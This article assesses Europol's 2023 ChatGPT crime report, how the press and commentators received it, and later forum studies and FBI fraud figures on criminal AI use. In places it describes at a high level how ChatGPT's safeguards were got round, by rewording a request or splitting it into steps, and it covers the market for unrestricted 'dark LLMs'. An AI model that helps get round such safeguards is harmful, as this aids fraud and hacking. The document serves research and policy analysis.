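# Reception and criticism of Europol's 2023 warning about ChatGPT and crime

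## What Europol published in March 2023 and what it was based on

Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) is a 14-page report on how criminals could misuse the chatbot ChatGPT. Europol, the European Union's police agency, published it on 27 March 2023, four months after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot. Europol warned that ChatGPT could make fraud, disinformation and simple hacking easier, and advised police forces to prepare for stronger versions.

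Europol supports the national police forces of the EU member states. For example, it helped investigators in Belgium, France and the Netherlands against Sky ECC, an encrypted messaging service that organised crime groups used, according to its own brochure. In October 2019 the member states' justice and interior ministers backed the creation of an Innovation Lab at the agency. They wanted it to watch new technology and develop tools that national forces could share, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security*. The Lab is small, with 16 members listed in a progress report of September 2023 (Europol, 2023). It had also written about deepfakes and policing in virtual worlds. The ChatGPT report opened a new series of short technology papers, Tech Watch Flash, according to Europol's press release, which Euro Security reprinted as *The criminal use of ChatGPT*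 (2023).

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text or code on request. By March 2023, ChatGPT had 100 million users, according to Security Management's *Europol Research Shares How ChatGPT Might Be Used to Facilitate, Fight Crime*. The free version used GPT-3.5. On 14 March, 13 days before Europol published its report, OpenAI gave paying subscribers a stronger model, GPT-4. OpenAI said GPT-4 was 82% less likely to answer requests for forbidden content, according to Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'*. Europol was in a position to test this claim about safeguards, the measures a provider uses to make a model refuse harmful requests.

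### The workshops

Europol's Innovation Lab held workshops with the agency's specialists in operational analysis, serious and organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and information technology. The specialists tried out requests that a criminal or an investigator might make of ChatGPT, which Europol picked because it was the best-known and most widely used LLM at the time. They found a range of criminal uses that worked on GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 came out, Europol tested these uses again. All of them still worked, and some of the harmful answers were more advanced.

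This second check is probably the most useful finding in the report, since it tested a company's safety claim within two weeks of the product's release. It does not refute OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI was describing forbidden requests in general, while Europol retested cases that its experts had already got to work on the older model. The finding's weight is hard to judge because the public text does not say how many cases Europol tested or how often ChatGPT refused.

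Workshops of this kind can show what a model will produce when someone who knows the subject asks the questions. Europol described the purpose similarly, as observing how an LLM behaves when put to criminal and police uses. The method cannot show how many criminals use ChatGPT, whether the results would work on a victim, or what harm follows. The public text also reports no comparison with an ordinary search engine and no trial with untrained people. The lack of such a trial matters for Europol's boldest claim, which concerns the skill barrier, meaning the knowledge a person needs to commit a given crime. A beginner may not notice when a script is broken or know what to ask next, as a cybercrime analyst would.

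Some of the missing detail may be in a longer version that Europol wrote for law enforcement only, which its progress report lists separately from the public one. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (2023), a note for national delegations, includes a few points that the public text does not. It names the online grooming of children as a possible abuse and lists uses for the police: help for officers who are new to a crime area, open-source research, intelligence analysis and the development of investigative tools. These points may come from the longer version or from a briefing, although the note's footnote refers only to the public report, which Europol had sent to the delegations a few days earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether the restricted version contains numbers or police cases.

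### Claims, qualifications and recommendations

Europol dealt first with phishing, in which messages impersonate a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or data. People could often spot such messages by their bad spelling and grammar. Europol argued that someone with basic English could use ChatGPT to write convincingly in the name of a company or person and adapt the story to the target, from a false investment offer to a payment order that seems to come from the boss. A fraudster could also use it to fake enthusiasm for an investment on social media. ChatGPT could write propaganda and disinformation quickly and in bulk, too. Europol added that some readers might trust such text more because it came from a machine and so seemed objective.

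Europol made a more modest claim about cybercrime, saying that ChatGPT could write basic malicious tools, such as phishing pages and harmful scripts for office documents. It expected GPT-4 to help more, because it was better at correcting errors in code, and called this "an invaluable resource" for a potential criminal with little technical knowledge. Europol said skilled offenders could use GPT-4 to refine or automate what they already did.

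Europol's broadest claim was that a person who knows nothing about a type of crime, such as burglary, terrorism, cybercrime or child sexual abuse, can learn about it by asking ChatGPT for an outline and then asking follow-up questions. Europol called this "explorative communication" and counted it among the technology's greatest effects. It also thought that dark LLMs, language models offered to criminals without safeguards, might become a key criminal business model.

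Europol qualified these claims in several places. It said that ChatGPT's answers were often basic, and often wrong while sounding plausible, and that the malicious code it produced was still simple. The safeguards could be bypassed fairly easily, but the best-known bypass did not work when the report was written. Europol also conceded that everything ChatGPT provides is already freely available on the internet, and that the gain is in getting it faster and as specific steps. TechRadar's *Europol warns ChatGPT is being used to commit crime* raised the question of what was new.

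The qualifications weaken the report's claims about hacking by unskilled users more than its claims about phishing and disinformation. A fraudster needs a message that sounds right, which ChatGPT could write well even when its facts were wrong, but a beginner who wants to break into a computer needs code that runs. The press release that Euro Security reprinted kept the phrases "grim outlook" and "invaluable resource" but left out ChatGPT's errors and the fact that the information was freely available. Journalists who read only the press release therefore saw a stronger warning than the one in the report.

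The five recommendations speak mainly to the police. Europol wanted:

- more awareness of the misuse of LLMs, so that loopholes come to light and providers close them quickly;
- police forces to understand the effect of LLMs on every crime area, so that they can better predict, prevent and investigate abuse;
- officers to build the skills to use such models themselves, including the ability to judge whether an answer is accurate or biased;
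- contact with the technology sector, to keep safety mechanisms under constant improvement;
- police forces to consider LLMs of their own, trained on their own specialised data, provided that they respect fundamental rights, protect confidential information and deal with biases before use.

Two of the five treat the police as future users of the technology. Europol did not recommend a ban or a new criminal offence. On the EU's planned AI Act, it noted only that the treatment of systems like ChatGPT was still uncertain.

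### Had criminals already used ChatGPT?

Most of the report concerns what criminals could do, but Europol also made two claims about what they had already done. It wrote that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, and that the first practical examples of criminal use had appeared "mere weeks" after the public release. For the malware claim, it cited a 19 December 2022 blog post by Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company.

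That post shows no criminals at work. Ben-Moshe, Gekker and Cohen (2022), in *OpwnAI*, describe an experiment of their own. They wanted to see whether AI could produce every part of a simple cyberattack, and set themselves the rule that they would not write a line of code. ChatGPT wrote a phishing email in the name of a hosting company and a malicious script for the Excel file that went with it. Codex, a separate OpenAI system for writing code, produced the program that gives the attacker control of the victim's computer. The researchers kept the code basic on purpose and said that simple procedures could defend against it. Europol credited the whole chain to ChatGPT, including a component that took commands in plain English, which in fact relied on Codex. (Check Point Research simplified the story in the same way when it later referred back to the experiment.)

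On 6 January 2023 the company followed up with better evidence, a study of underground forums, where people trade criminal tools, services and advice online. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes three cases from late December. On 21 December a forum member called USDoD posted a script for encrypting files, said it was his first, and confirmed that OpenAI's tool had helped him finish it. Someone who fixed its errors could turn it into ransomware, which locks a victim's files for payment. On 29 December another member shared a program that searches a computer for common file types and sends copies to the attacker. On 31 December a third showed how to build an illegal online marketplace with ChatGPT, and his sample code looked up cryptocurrency prices. Other threads discussed selling AI-generated pictures and e-books, which is much less serious.

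The first of these posts appeared three weeks after ChatGPT's release, so Europol's "mere weeks" is accurate. But three forum posts are limited evidence, and none describes an attack or a victim. Check Point Research called the tools "pretty basic" and said it was too early to tell whether ChatGPT would become a favourite of the dark web. It also wrote that many of the cybercriminals using OpenAI's tools had no development skills at all, but its own cases only partly support this. The person who wrote the file-stealing program was skilled and apparently teaching others. USDoD had limited technical skills but was already an established dealer in stolen databases.

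Oddly, none of the 18 footnotes in Europol's report leads to this study, even though Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) had reported on it in January, eleven weeks before the report appeared. None leads to a police investigation either. On the public evidence, Europol was right that criminals had begun to use ChatGPT, but it cited the wrong source. This use amounted to people trying the tool out and showing each other the results.

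### Earlier official warnings

At least four government agencies in three countries had published warnings about ChatGPT and crime before Europol's report.

The earliest of these came on 17 January 2023 from the Health Sector Cybersecurity Coordination Center (HC3), which advises American health care organisations. HC3 (2023) wrote that attackers could now use AI effectively for malware and phishing, but that such use was still very limited and required a sophisticated user. TechTarget's *HC3 Warns Healthcare of AI's Use in Malware Development* reports that HC3's example of criminal use was an encryption script posted on an underground forum on 21 December, evidently the one by USDoD.

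Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) followed on 10 February. CSA (2023) went through the stages of a cyberattack and rated ChatGPT's contribution to each out of five stars; no rating exceeded three. The agency expected novices to gain most, because ChatGPT explains hacking tools clearly. It gave phishing one of the higher ratings but described malware writing as still "mostly an extended proof-of-concept". Its evidence of actual criminal use came from Check Point Research and another security company, Recorded Future, whose study *I, Chatbot* (2023) had come out on 26 January. The official warnings that winter drew on the same small set of forum posts.

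The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its assessment on 14 March, the day GPT-4 was released. In *ChatGPT and large language models*, David C and Paul J expected more convincing phishing emails, especially from attackers with technical ability but poor language skills. They also expected attackers to try techniques that were new to them. They saw only a low risk that a less skilled attacker would write highly capable malware, because an LLM sounds convincing whether or not it is right. It therefore mainly saves time for experts, who can check the result. For complex malware, they thought even experts would, at the time, do better to start from scratch.

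Six days later the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, addressed the companies that make such tools. Its *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones* lists phishing emails, fake websites, fake reviews and malware among the things fraudsters can produce with chatbots. The FTC also reminded developers that the law on deceptive conduct may apply to them. It wrote of evidence that fraudsters "can use" these tools, but a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *FTC Warns Companies of the Potentially Deceptive Uses of AI Tools* (2023), stated that fraudsters had used them.

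Europol's warning came after others published that winter, which dealt with cyberattacks or consumer fraud. Europol also covered terrorism, propaganda and child sexual abuse, and it had tested its cases on GPT-4.

Europol's report differed from the others on how much skill criminals would still need. Europol concluded that it would become "easier than ever" to commit crimes with no prior knowledge. HC3 thought that only a sophisticated user could get useful results, and David C and Paul J of the NCSC gave the advantage to experts. Even CSA, which saw the greatest benefit for novices, believed that most of them could not turn ChatGPT's code into a real attack. The views differed partly because David C and Paul J were considering highly capable malware, while Europol was considering mostly phishing and basic tools. But Europol's conclusion covers crime in general, and workshops in which specialists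 used ChatGPT were a weak basis for a forecast about beginners.

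## How the press and security commentators received the report

Three international news agencies, Reuters, AFP and dpa, covered Europol's warning on the day it came out, 27 March 2023. Foo Yun Chee wrote the Reuters report in Brussels, and The Star in Malaysia reprinted it. The AFP report ran in the United States as SecurityWeek's *‘Grim’ Criminal Abuse of ChatGPT is Coming, Europol Warns*, in Turkey as TRT World's *Europol warns about criminal abuse of ChatGPT*, in Bangladesh as The Daily Star's *‘Grim’ criminal abuse of ChatGPT is coming*, and in India on NDTV. The dpa report, reprinted in North Macedonia as MIA's *Europol issues warning on criminal use of ChatGPT* (2023), began by saying that chatbots have a "dark side". In Ireland, The Journal's *ChatGPT's ability to draft realistic texts makes it tool for scammers* reported that Europol had "war-gamed" criminal uses and sent the study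 to police forces, including the Irish police.

The trade press covered the report within days, and each outlet focused on what mattered to its readers. Legal Futures' *Lawyers face enhanced risk in “grim” AI-fuelled crime outlook* warned law firms that they could no longer rely on bad grammar to spot a fraud attempt. The British technology magazine Computing led with the forecast about dark LLMs in *Europol: 'Dark LLMs' may become a key criminal business model*. The law journal eucrim gave one of the more exact descriptions in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*, which said that the workshops tested how ChatGPT responds to potentially criminal requests. Security Management covered the police uses as well as the criminal ones and put its own questions to ChatGPT, which declined to answer when asked how it might facilitate crime. This does not contradict Europol, which had said that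 the safeguards fail when a user rewords a request or splits it into steps.

Much of this coverage was second-hand. TechRadar and SC Magazine both credited The Register, a British technology site. *Europol report warns against criminal uses of generative AI* (2023), from the privacy association IAPP, credited the Brussels news site Euractiv. Help Net Security's *Europol details ChatGPT's potential for criminal abuse* consists mostly of Europol's press release. The number of articles therefore adds little to the evidence, because their writers repeated the same few sentences and tested nothing themselves.

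Two bigger AI stories broke in the same week. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data.

### How the wording changed

Journalists differed on whether Europol was describing crimes that might happen or crimes that were already happening.

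| Text | On criminal use of ChatGPT | On learning about burglary and terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Europol's report | Mostly what criminals could do, with some remarks on "active exploitation" | ChatGPT "can be used to learn" about them |
| Foo, for Reuters | Europol warned about "potential misuse" | Not mentioned |
| AFP, in SecurityWeek | Criminals "are set to take advantage" | Criminals could use ChatGPT for information on them |
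| TechRadar | ChatGPT "is being used to commit crime" | Criminals "are using it to learn" |

The Reuters report is the most cautious. Foo wrote that criminals with little technical knowledge "could turn to ChatGPT" for malicious code, and covered only fraud, disinformation and cybercrime, the three areas in Europol's press release. AFP's opening sentence presents the abuse as a future certainty, but the details that follow return to "could". AFP also described the Check Point experiment as a study of what the chatbot can do. This is closer to the original than Europol's account, which used the experiment to support a claim about real criminals.

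Europol had written that a person can use ChatGPT to learn about crimes such as burglary and terrorism, but TechRadar reported Europol as saying that criminals were doing this, and added identity theft to the list. Europol's public report contains no case of anyone learning burglary or terrorism from ChatGPT. TechRadar also wrote that criminals seemed to have got around GPT-4's protections "with relative ease", although the people who got harmful answers from the new model were Europol's own specialists, who were testing it.

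Europol is partly to blame for this. TechRadar correctly quoted its remark that criminals "were fast seen coming up with concrete criminal exploitations". Europol also wrote of the "active exploitation" of ChatGPT by threat actors, and told police forces that the impact of LLMs "can be seen already". Its only specific example concerned malware, but it did not limit these remarks to malware, so a hurried reader could easily apply them to every crime in the report.

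The press release left out ChatGPT's weaknesses, but it made a weaker claim than the report about what criminals were already doing. Where the report has "active exploitation", the press release has "potential exploitation", the phrase that Reuters and AFP quoted. SC Magazine was among the outlets that made the stronger claim, writing that threat actors "have already been leveraging ChatGPT" for cybercrime and fraud. SC Magazine and TechRadar both relied on The Register, so the stronger reading may have started there.

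Legal Futures reported that developers' efforts to build in safeguards were "likely to fail". This went further than Europol, which had found many safeguards easy to bypass but had also noted that developers were closing some of the loopholes.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a website that collects news about harm from AI. It separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which harm is plausible. OECD's *Europol Warns of Criminal Exploitation of ChatGPT and LLMs* lists the warning as a hazard because the news article behind the entry reported no specific harm. That is a fair reading of Europol's evidence, but it should not count as the OECD's judgement, because the website labels the text as AI-generated and says its information does not represent the organisation's official views. The summary is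 also unclear on the main point of whether criminals already exploit ChatGPT, since it says they "are exploiting or could exploit" it.

### Security companies

The outside commentators journalists quoted on the report mostly ran security companies, and their warnings were stronger than Europol's. In Silicon Republic's *Europol warns ChatGPT in the wrong hands can worsen crime* (2023), Rachel Jones, chief executive of SnapDragon Monitoring, said such technology could become "a cyber weapon of severe destruction". She advised businesses to warn their customers and watch for fake copies of their websites, and said AI tools could help find these copies and get them taken down. SnapDragon sells this kind of service as part of its online brand protection.

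Julia O'Toole, chief executive of MyCena Security Solutions, said that ChatGPT could "completely reform the phishing world, in favour of the bad guys", according to Computer Weekly's *Europol warns cops to prep for malicious AI abuse*. MyCena sells software that controls employees' access and passwords, which phishing emails often try to steal. O'Toole argued that criminals could use ChatGPT to gather information about a company, such as the events its staff attend, and then write a believable email. Europol also found that ChatGPT could help criminals write such emails. But it had pointed out that most of ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021 and that its answers gave no sources, so it is doubtful that the March 2023 version could gather the information O'Toole described.

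Help Net Security placed O'Toole's statement in the middle of Europol's press text. It named her as the source of the quotation but printed Europol's words without quotation marks, so a reader could easily mistake her view for part of the findings.

Malwarebytes had a commercial interest in the warning because it sells antivirus software, but it published one of the more careful summaries. *ChatGPT helps both criminals and law enforcement, says Europol report* (2023) sets out the weaknesses of ChatGPT before it turns to crime, and ends with an offer of a free trial. None of the three companies added a criminal case of its own, so their comments show that the industry found the warning plausible and useful, but do not confirm it.

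### The objection that it was nothing new

Few people criticised Europol's report by name. The objections came mostly from unnamed readers on discussion sites, and no security researcher, academic or campaign group is known to have made them about this report in particular.

TechRadar called "what's new?" the biggest question the report raised. IAPP quoted Europol's concession that the information was already on the internet, and Security Management paraphrased it. Europol answered that specific steps and follow-up questions make it "significantly easier" to understand a crime and carry it out, whereas search engine users have to find and summarise the material themselves.

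This answer is reasonable because public information can still take a beginner days to put together. But Europol did not measure the time saved, and the answer is stronger for some crimes than for others. Instructions for breaking into a house were easy to find before ChatGPT, and knowing them is only a small part of a burglary. Phishing depends heavily on the text of the message, and ChatGPT can write a new message for each victim, which older search engines could not do.

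Commenters on Slashdot, an American technology forum that carried the Reuters text, raised a broader version of the objection. Below *Europol Sounds Alarm About Criminal Use of ChatGPT, Sees Grim Outlook*, one reader asked for any tool "that hasn't been used for criminal purposes" and joked about banning electricity. Another replied that a person can stab someone with a spoon but can't use it to help run a confidence scam. The second reader is right that tools differ in which crimes they help with and how much. The first reader's complaint also does not apply to Europol's position, since Europol did not propose to ban anything.

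The warning was not new either. Rob Thubron of the technology site TechSpot, in *Europol warns of ChatGPT's potential criminal applications*, in passing called Europol "the latest organization" to warn about criminals and the chatbot. The earlier American, Singaporean and British warnings covered phishing and malware.

### The objection that it overstated the danger

In the news coverage, Computer Weekly came closest to this objection. After listing malware among Europol's concerns, the magazine added that the cyber security community saw this effect as "a little more long-term", but it did not name anyone who held that view. More general criticism came later from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), who study cybercrime forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, they call the role of LLMs without safeguards as hacking instructors "overstated", though they are discussing talk of AI and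 crime in general rather than Europol's report.

In Europol's defence, its report listed ChatGPT's limits. Besides mentioning the errors and simple code, it warned that small changes in the wording of a question can produce a different answer, and that ChatGPT usually guesses what an unclear question means when it should ask. Malwarebytes reported most of these limits to its readers.

The defence works for the chapters on particular crimes, where Europol described the malicious tools as basic, but less well for the conclusion, where Europol looked ahead to dark LLMs and predicted that crime would become "easier than ever" for people with no prior knowledge. Europol expected later models to improve but did not otherwise explain there how such people would deal with wrong answers.

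Slashdot readers also doubted the warning about phishing, the best-supported part of the report. One argued that scammers write badly on purpose, to put off everyone except the most gullible. If so, better English would be of little use to them. This may be true of scams in which the criminal must write to each victim for weeks and does not want to waste time on sceptics. It does not fit Europol's other examples, such as an email in a company's name or a payment order that seems to come from the boss, because these work only if the message looks genuine. A second reader doubted that ChatGPT would raise the threat at all, because fraud was already so common that this reader threw away most emails unread.

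Another reader asked why Europol worried about fake text when there were crimes such as homicide. Someone replied that fraud was one of the largest categories in the crime statistics the reader had linked to. The reply is fair, and Europol had never suggested that fraud was worse than homicide.

### Advice for the police but not for the public

A reader on Boing Boing's online forum complained in the thread *You can call me AI* that Europol's recommendations "more or less leave the average citizen on their own". The reader summed up the advice as "educate" and "invest".

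This description is correct. All five recommendations concern the police or their contacts with technology companies, and none offers advice to possible victims. Although Europol wrote the report for police forces and stated this in its subtitle, *The impact of Large Language Models on Law Enforcement*, it also released a public version and gave raising awareness as an aim in its press release. It told the public that spelling mistakes would no longer give a fraudster away, but not what to look for instead.

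Some of the missing advice came from a company with a commercial interest in the subject. In Silicon Republic, Rachel Jones recommended distrusting any email that asks for personal or financial information, going to a website directly instead of clicking a link, and telephoning the organisation if a request seems urgent. The advice is ordinary, but it suits the problem Europol described because it still works when an email contains no mistakes. On Slashdot, one reader called for teaching critical thinking. Another replied that this was necessary but not enough, because people rely on experts they trust, and that stops working once they cannot tell whether a message really comes from the expert.

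### The police's own interest in AI

Police forces that warn about criminals using AI may also want AI tools and powers for themselves. Campaign groups have made this argument about European policing, though apparently not about the ChatGPT report. Statewatch, a London civil liberties group, published the fullest version in *Automating Authority*, where Jones and Lanneau (2025) write that police and state officials often justify AI by the need to "keep pace" with criminals. They accept that AI may well make policing more efficient, but doubt that more police power is the right answer to complex social problems.

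The European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, connects national forces with Europol's Innovation Lab, which wrote the ChatGPT report. According to Jones and Lanneau, the board's group on AI lobbied to weaken the safeguards in the EU's AI Act. According to a document they obtained, this lobbying led to "important changes" in the position of the member states' governments.

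Europol itself has large plans for using AI. In 2022, its officials urged the European Commission to ensure that police could use AI tools in investigations and to avoid the limits planned in the AI Act, according to Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*. An internal roadmap from 2023, the year of the ChatGPT report, listed 25 possible AI models for tasks such as working out where a picture was taken. Europol told the magazine that human experts check any AI output before the agency uses it, and that its handling of personal data is tightly supervised.

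The Innovation Lab also acted on its own advice about police LLMs. It worked with several European police agencies to build and test a prototype that finds passages in a set of documents and gives them to an LLM, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Policing in an AI-Driven World*. A later Lab report called generative AI "a treasure trove of possibilities" for the police and suggested using LLMs for intelligence analysis and paperwork, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol: GenAI Offers “Treasure Trove of Possibilities”*.

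The link between the warning and Europol's legal powers is weaker. The ChatGPT report did not ask for new powers. A Slashdot reader objected to Reuters calling Europol a "police force", since it cannot act independently in the member states. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of more than 50 civil society groups and experts, likewise notes that only national authorities may use coercive measures under the EU treaties. EDRi (2025) opposed a planned extension of Europol's powers and told the Commission there was no evidence that it was necessary. Its submission deals mainly with data collection, data exchanges with countries outside the EU and the policing of online speech, and does not mention the ChatGPT report.

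Europol clearly had an interest in police use of AI, which it acknowledged in its recommendations, but that does not make its warning wrong. Non-police agencies that protect hospitals, computer networks and consumers had given similar warnings about phishing that winter. Those warnings give less support to Europol's claim that people without any knowledge would find crime easier than ever, so readers have more reason to want evidence from outside the police for that claim.

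## What later evidence on criminal use says about the warning

Enough time has passed to test three of Europol's forecasts: that unskilled people would become able to commit cybercrime, that fraud would become more convincing and larger in scale, and that dark LLMs might become a key criminal business. Two groups of academics have since studied what criminals write about AI on underground forums, and police agencies have published complaint figures and threat assessments. Neither forum study cites Europol's report, so they test its claims only incidentally.

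### What the forum studies measured

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. They searched it for AI terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write a program from plain-language instructions) and kept the threads that began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025, but many were irrelevant because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

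The researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 300 at random and 300 by topic, and used an LLM on their own computers to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to concern AI coding. About a fifth of the LLM's picks were unrelated. The random sample matters because the LLM's picks alone would have made AI coding look far more common on the forums than it was. A later version of the study extends the data to 10 July 2026 and adds close readings of 575 threads.

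In the second study, *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymity network Tor. The posts and comments were written between February 2018 and January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages of fraud: hacking tools, stolen data, techniques, forged identities, carrying out the fraud, and cashing out. Then they counted the posts and comments that contained any of 32 AI-related expressions.

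Sundriyal and colleagues found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, or 0.30% of the total. The hacking community accounted for 682 of them, but AI came up in only 1.04% of that community's posts and comments. They write that AI "saturates" the communities where members build up knowledge, which is a strong word for a share of about 1%. The growth is clearer, with mentions rising from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT to 29.1 a month afterwards.

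The two small communities for carrying out fraud and cashing out had only eight mentions between them. At the forum's average rate, they would have had about 52. But a word count can miss a lot of use, because someone who uses ChatGPT to write to a bank's customers has no particular reason to name it in a thread about that bank.

Both studies also cover only forums that anyone can join, so they largely miss invitation-only groups, large criminal organisations and state hackers, who mostly talk elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful criminal tool normally produces guides, add-ons and people selling help, some of which they would expect to see on open forums. They concede that successful users may keep quiet and that some communities may have moved to Discord or Telegram. Their argument is stronger for beginners, who have to ask for help somewhere, than for professionals.

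### Whether beginners became able to commit cybercrime

On the forums, LLMs mainly helped people who could already program. Members told each other that users who don't understand code well enough to see which part has failed won't know what to ask next. When one member posted instructions for using an AI model to hide malware from antivirus software, another joked that such work would make a security analyst's job easy. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using an LLM to discover a new security hole. David C and Paul J of the NCSC had expected much the same in March 2023.

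Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than out of chatbots, which points to a weakness in Europol's reasoning. Europol considered what ChatGPT could do for a person with no technical knowledge, but not what that person could already buy. Criminals have sold attacks as a service since the 2000s, often with customer support, and a chatbot that writes basic malicious code adds little to what they offer. Europol's newest cybercrime assessment, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), describes some ransomware operators that let almost anyone sign up and use their platform for a share of the ransom. It also describes a long-running service, Phobos, that let customers adapt an attack with very little technical expertise.

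Europol had also thought that people would learn about crime by questioning ChatGPT step by step. Hughes and colleagues doubt that this replaces the usual way of getting into cybercrime, because newcomers to hacking forums want company and standing as much as information. Several forum members objected to chatbot posts because they had come to talk to people.

In January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for coding. They used it mostly for ordinary programming tasks that supported an illegal business. Beginners complained that they still could not get anything useful out of it without expertise. Others finished a program but found no way to make money from it.

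Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that their results "only partially corroborate" the common view that AI lowers the barrier to cybercrime. They leave open whether fraudsters have little use for AI, have not yet adopted it, or do not discuss it in semi-public places.

Europol still holds its view. In its new assessment, dated 28 April 2026 (Riehle, 2026, *IOCTA 2026*), the agency writes that accessible AI tools allow cybercriminals to "lower the barrier to entry". It does not say how many offenders lacked the skills before. Europol describes its data as mainly qualitative: intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025, its own specialists' knowledge, and outside reports. Part of the disagreement is probably because investigators on major cases meet criminals whose methods succeeded, while the forum researchers also saw people who tried and gave up.

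Timing may explain the rest. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The Dread data end in January 2026 and the CrimeBB data in July, so neither study could have detected this.

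The autumn rise does not prove Europol right about beginners, however. The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. The rise could come from newcomers or from experienced attackers who now get more done in a day. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing who the attackers are and what they could do before.

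Europol's forecast about hacking had not come true by July 2026, at least among people who use open forums. The question has been open again since September. Neither study tests what Europol wrote about burglary or terrorism.

### Whether fraud became more convincing and larger in scale

The evidence fits this forecast much better. Two years after the ChatGPT report, Europol warned in its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) that AI let gangs write to victims in several languages, impersonate people realistically and expand around the world at lower cost, according to the news report *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*.

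By 2026 Europol was calling fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. It described criminals who used AI to pose as bank staff or police officers and to write scripts for call centres. Some used voice chatbots to screen possible victims before a human took over. In this respect, criminal use went further than Europol had predicted in its 2023 report, which dealt almost entirely with text.

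The forum research partly supports this. Hughes and colleagues found real effects in three areas that criminals had already automated: social media bots, websites built to trick search engines, and romance scams. People running these websites filled many pages with AI text to earn money from advertising. Many did so because their income was falling, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries and on users asking chatbots instead of searching. They needed more pages to earn the same money, and still had to edit the text by hand so that Google would not rank the sites lower.

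In romance scams and the sale of fake sexual content, members used AI to write to more people at once or to make a false identity more believable. In early 2025 one member described answering customers in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, appearing on a video call with an artificial face. Better fakes did not always bring in more money. Members complained that victims had become more suspicious and that some now turned to chatbots for romance. A few concluded that a real person was now worth more, and charged more.

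The forums contained little about fraud against companies beyond discussion of news reports. Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups run these schemes and do not discuss them on the forums. Europol's investigators deal with such groups, so the forum evidence and Europol's hardly contradict each other on this point.

The closest thing to a count of AI-related crime comes from the United States, where the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes reports from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints as AI-related (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). In coverage of the report, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the AI-related losses from investment scams, and Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives those from business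 email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

| Losses reported for 2025 | Total | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | just over $30 million | about 1% |

The 1% share in the last row is surprisingly low if Europol was right to expect ChatGPT to help with this kind of fraud. The most likely explanation is that victims cannot tell when AI wrote a message. A well-written email from an AI looks like one from a person, whereas an investor who has watched a fake video of a celebrity may later realise it was fake.

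The FBI said that its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is too confident, because the count covers complaints that refer to AI, and victims can be wrong about whether AI was used. Some investment scams may have been labelled AI-related only because the fraudster promised profits from an AI trading program. The true figure is probably higher, but nobody has shown by how much.

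The figures also don't show a trend in AI fraud, because the FBI first counted it separately in 2025, as the news site PPC Land points out. The FBI's figures for total losses go back further. Losses more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, with almost all of that rise coming before ChatGPT existed, and then took three years to double again, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025.

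Criminals also had ways to grow that don't depend on LLMs. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of the 2025 losses to cryptocurrency investment scams, which gangs in Southeast Asia largely run with the forced labour of trafficked people. Europol describes a Latvian group that used 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards to rent out telephone numbers to fraudsters, who opened more than 49 million online accounts with the numbers. Both kinds of criminals can still use an LLM to write their messages.

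Europol was therefore right that fraud would become more convincing. Fraud also grew, as Europol had predicted. AI very likely contributed to that growth, but the available figures are not enough to determine how much.

### Whether dark LLMs became a key criminal business

A market for dark LLMs did appear soon after Europol's report. Hughes and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues, who examined 212 such services in 2023 and found that they ran on only eight underlying systems. Until late 2024, sellers advertised new models on most of the large forums.

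Few buyers seem to have been satisfied. Forum members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted the model's answers on forbidden subjects, which were usually very general. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned from these products or built working tools with them. The apparent developers of one much-publicised service withdrew it and complained about the press, writing that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Discussion of dark LLMs has declined since early 2024. On Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues counted 109 mentions of such products in eight years of posts and comments, and 375 of ChatGPT alone.

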